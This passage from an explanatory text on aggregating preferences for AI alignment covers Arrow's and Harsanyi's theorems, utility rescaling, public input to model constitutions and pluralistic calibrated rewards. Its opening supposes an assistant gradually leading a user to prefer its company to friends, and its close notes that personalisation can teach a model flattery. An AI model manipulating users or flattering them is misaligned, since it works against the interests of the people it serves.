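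This is a good reply to the problem of ignorance, but it doesn't cover preferences that change without becoming better informed. Suppose an assistant gradually leads a user to prefer its company to that of friends. If asked a year later, the user would sincerely approve of the change, and might not have any fact wrong. Someone has to judge whether such a change is acceptable, and they can't rely on the user's preferences to decide, because those are what changed.

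### Why rankings are not enough

The next assumption is that different people's preferences can go into one calculation. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from around 1950, shows how little is possible with rankings alone. Suppose there are at least three answers, people may rank them in any order, and a rule must turn their rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Two further conditions seem mild:

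- If everybody prefers one answer to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences, meet all these conditions. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the two listed conditions but can produce a cycle. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking, but in the ankle example the two-page survey (C) affected whether the one-line verdict (A) ranked above the verdict with reasons (B).

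In a ranking, the only clue to how strongly someone prefers A to B is the number of other answers ranked between them. The Borda count uses this clue, but the second condition forbids using it. Utilities give the strength directly, so a rule that ranks answers by average utility can meet every condition.

Using utilities instead of rankings avoids Arrow's theorem only if the utilities are comparable between people, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. If each person's utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, someone who values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 is indistinguishable from someone who values them at 0.51 and 0.50, because changing the zero and the unit turns one pair of numbers into the other. If the group's ranking of A and B also mustn't depend on other answers, it can depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

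### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem, introduced earlier as an argument for the average, starts from utilities that describe choices under risk. In the earlier example with answers P, Q and R, everyone is indifferent between Q and a coin toss between P and R, so society must be indifferent too. If society also values a coin toss at the average value of its two outcomes, Q must be worth exactly halfway between P and R. Applying this argument to every possible mixture leaves only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect any choice):

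$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights $w_i$. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 leaves every decision the same, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the units of each person's utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who rely on the theorem, assume the designer supplies the weights.

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' summary, someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each possibility the same probability and maximise the expected result. This is an attractive picture of impartiality, but that person still has to compare being the runner who wants one line with being the runner who wants two pages, and the theorem doesn't provide that comparison.

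A common shortcut is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst answer is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. It looks like harmless tidying, but it can decide who wins. In the earlier example of strategic scores, 55% of users valued A at 0.7 and B at 0.5, while the other 45% valued A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. The last row of the table adds an answer D that is worth 0 to everybody:

| Utilities | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
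|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.475 | 0.545 | B |
| Rescaled, A and B only | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Rescaled, with D added | 0.70 | 0.84 | B |

With only two answers, rescaling gives each person's favourite a utility of 1 and the other 0, so averaging utilities amounts to a majority vote. Adding D, which nobody wants, reverses the result because it changes the range of each person's utilities. Arrow's second condition rules out this dependence on other answers.

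Rescaling treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone. A patient who might take the wrong dose of a medicine then counts no more than someone mildly curious about the drug. One could defend this as giving each person an equal say, though that is a different aim from equal concern for people's welfare. Rescaling also limits what people gain by exaggerating.

Assuming that everyone has the same choice sharpness, or wants the same amount of evidence before choosing, is a similar decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that comparisons between people need a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't supply. They don't claim that such comparisons are impossible, since one person's severe illness plainly matters more than another's discomfort in wearing a mask.

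### Raters, users and everyone else

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft a letter telling a tenant to leave. A paid rater who compares two drafts has nothing at stake and may not know the law. The landlord, as the user, knows the situation and may prefer a threatening letter. The tenant bears the consequences but doesn't rate the drafts. The wider public, which includes the next tenant, has an interest in landlords following the law.

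Better sampling can make the raters more like the users, but even perfect data from every landlord who uses the assistant wouldn't show what their tenants want. Maximin can also leave the tenants out, since it protects the worst-off party only among those the developer has included.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing who decides according to what is at stake. Most users might enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the developer could give copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harm, the developer could give priority to the people most likely to suffer it, who also tend to know most about it. Giving them priority works less well when they have an interest in blocking a legitimate request, since a tenant, for example, shouldn't be able to veto every lawful letter from a landlord.

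One way to draw that line is to ask what people can fairly claim, not only what they prefer. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose that alignment means treating people's claims fairly. They reject two popular aims, following the user's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when an assistant affects several parties. They also think both aims lack the right kind of justification, since developers owe a justification to everyone the system affects, including people with different moral beliefs. They would instead align assistants with principles that result from a fair process. Such principles might let the tenant object to a letter that misstates the law, however much the landlord likes it, but not to an accurate one.

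People can also disagree about which process is fair. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to give good enough grounds for thinking a morally controversial answer right, or to make imposing it politically legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful because agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on one scale for everybody's welfare. Where people haven't agreed on rules, their proposal would let a system follow rules that people *would* accept. This saves much negotiation but gives considerable power to whoever works out what people who weren't consulted would have accepted.

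### Asking the public

Some laboratories have consulted people outside the company about principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 1,000 American adults, sampled to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, which rules an assistant should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions into a constitution. They then trained one model on it and another on one that Anthropic had written.

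The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious prompts, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

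This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the participants got the assistant they wanted, because the tests measured bias and ability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the result but warns that the process lets the majority's principles govern everyone. Requiring principles to have support from groups with different opinions reduces this danger, but it leaves out the questions on which the groups disagree, and the model still has to answer those somehow. The participants also all came from one country, while people in many countries use the company's models.

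OpenAI first took a different approach, an open call for prototypes of democratic procedures (*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, 2024). In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave. It reported broad agreement and revised some passages where people disagreed with the text. In both companies' exercises, the public gave advice and the company decided what to do with it.

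### Keeping the disagreement

All these procedures end in one set of rules or one policy. Another option is to stop looking for a single compromise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of rewards whose disagreements match those of the population. For any two answers, the share of rewards that favour the first should equal its win rate. If $\hat p$ is the share among the rewards, counted by their weights, and $p$ is the share among people, the aim is

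$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. In the ankle example, three rewards with weights of 55%, 40% and 5%, one for each group's ranking, would have no error at all.

The developer needs to know how annotators split on each pair but not who they were. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so a small set can be fairly accurate. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so they build theirs one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the observed splits, then repeatedly fit another to the remaining errors and adjust the weights.

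They tried this on four data sets, with up to eight rewards built on Llama 3 8B for each. Three data sets contained human judgements and one used scores from other models. On prompts held back from training, two to four rewards often reproduced the splits better than any single reward that gives all the weight to one answer could, and the gains levelled off at about six rewards. This comparison favours the new method, because such a single reward has to count a 55–45 split as 100–0, while a Bradley–Terry reward read as a probability could represent that split exactly. The advantage of several rewards is that each can be used to train a policy with a coherent point of view.

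A developer can use those policies in three ways, and the ankle example shows the drawback of each. The first is to show the answers side by side. Every runner then finds their favourite, but the 55% who wanted one line have to look for it among several paragraphs. Showing several answers suits open questions better than factual ones, where a wrong dose of medicine could appear next to the right one.

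The second is to pick a policy at random according to the weights, which varies the answers from one request to the next. If each policy always gives its favourite answer, a runner gets their own favourite only 46.5% of the time on average. Always giving the one-line verdict would raise this to 55%, but the same 45% of runners would never get their favourite. Halpern and colleagues recommend random choice mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

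The third is to match the policy to what the user says they want. All the runners could then have their favourite answer, provided they know what to ask for and the set contains a policy that offers it. The second condition can fail even when the set is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the rewards have these rankings and weights:

| Weight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
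| 50% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 5% | A | C | B |

The win rates exactly match the real population's, but no reward ranks C first, so the 5% who want two pages have no policy of their own. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't rule this out. Asking people to rank more than two answers at once would help.

They also show how to remove rewards that disagree with the population unusually often, in case one of them endorses something most people would strongly reject. The same filter could remove a harmless minority's reward. The ranking held by runners who want two pages conflicts with a random user's on 68% of pairs, more than twice the lowest rate any ranking could achieve (32%), so a strict filter would drop it.

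A fully personalised model wouldn't limit users to a small set of options, but it would need more data about each user. Halpern and colleagues keep their set small partly because they fear that extreme personalisation would reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. Personalisation could also worsen flattery, because a model fitted to one person's ratings can learn exactly which compliments that person likes, without other people's ratings to counteract this. It also doesn't protect people outside the conversation, and an assistant that fits the landlord perfectly may write the letter that is worst for the tenant.
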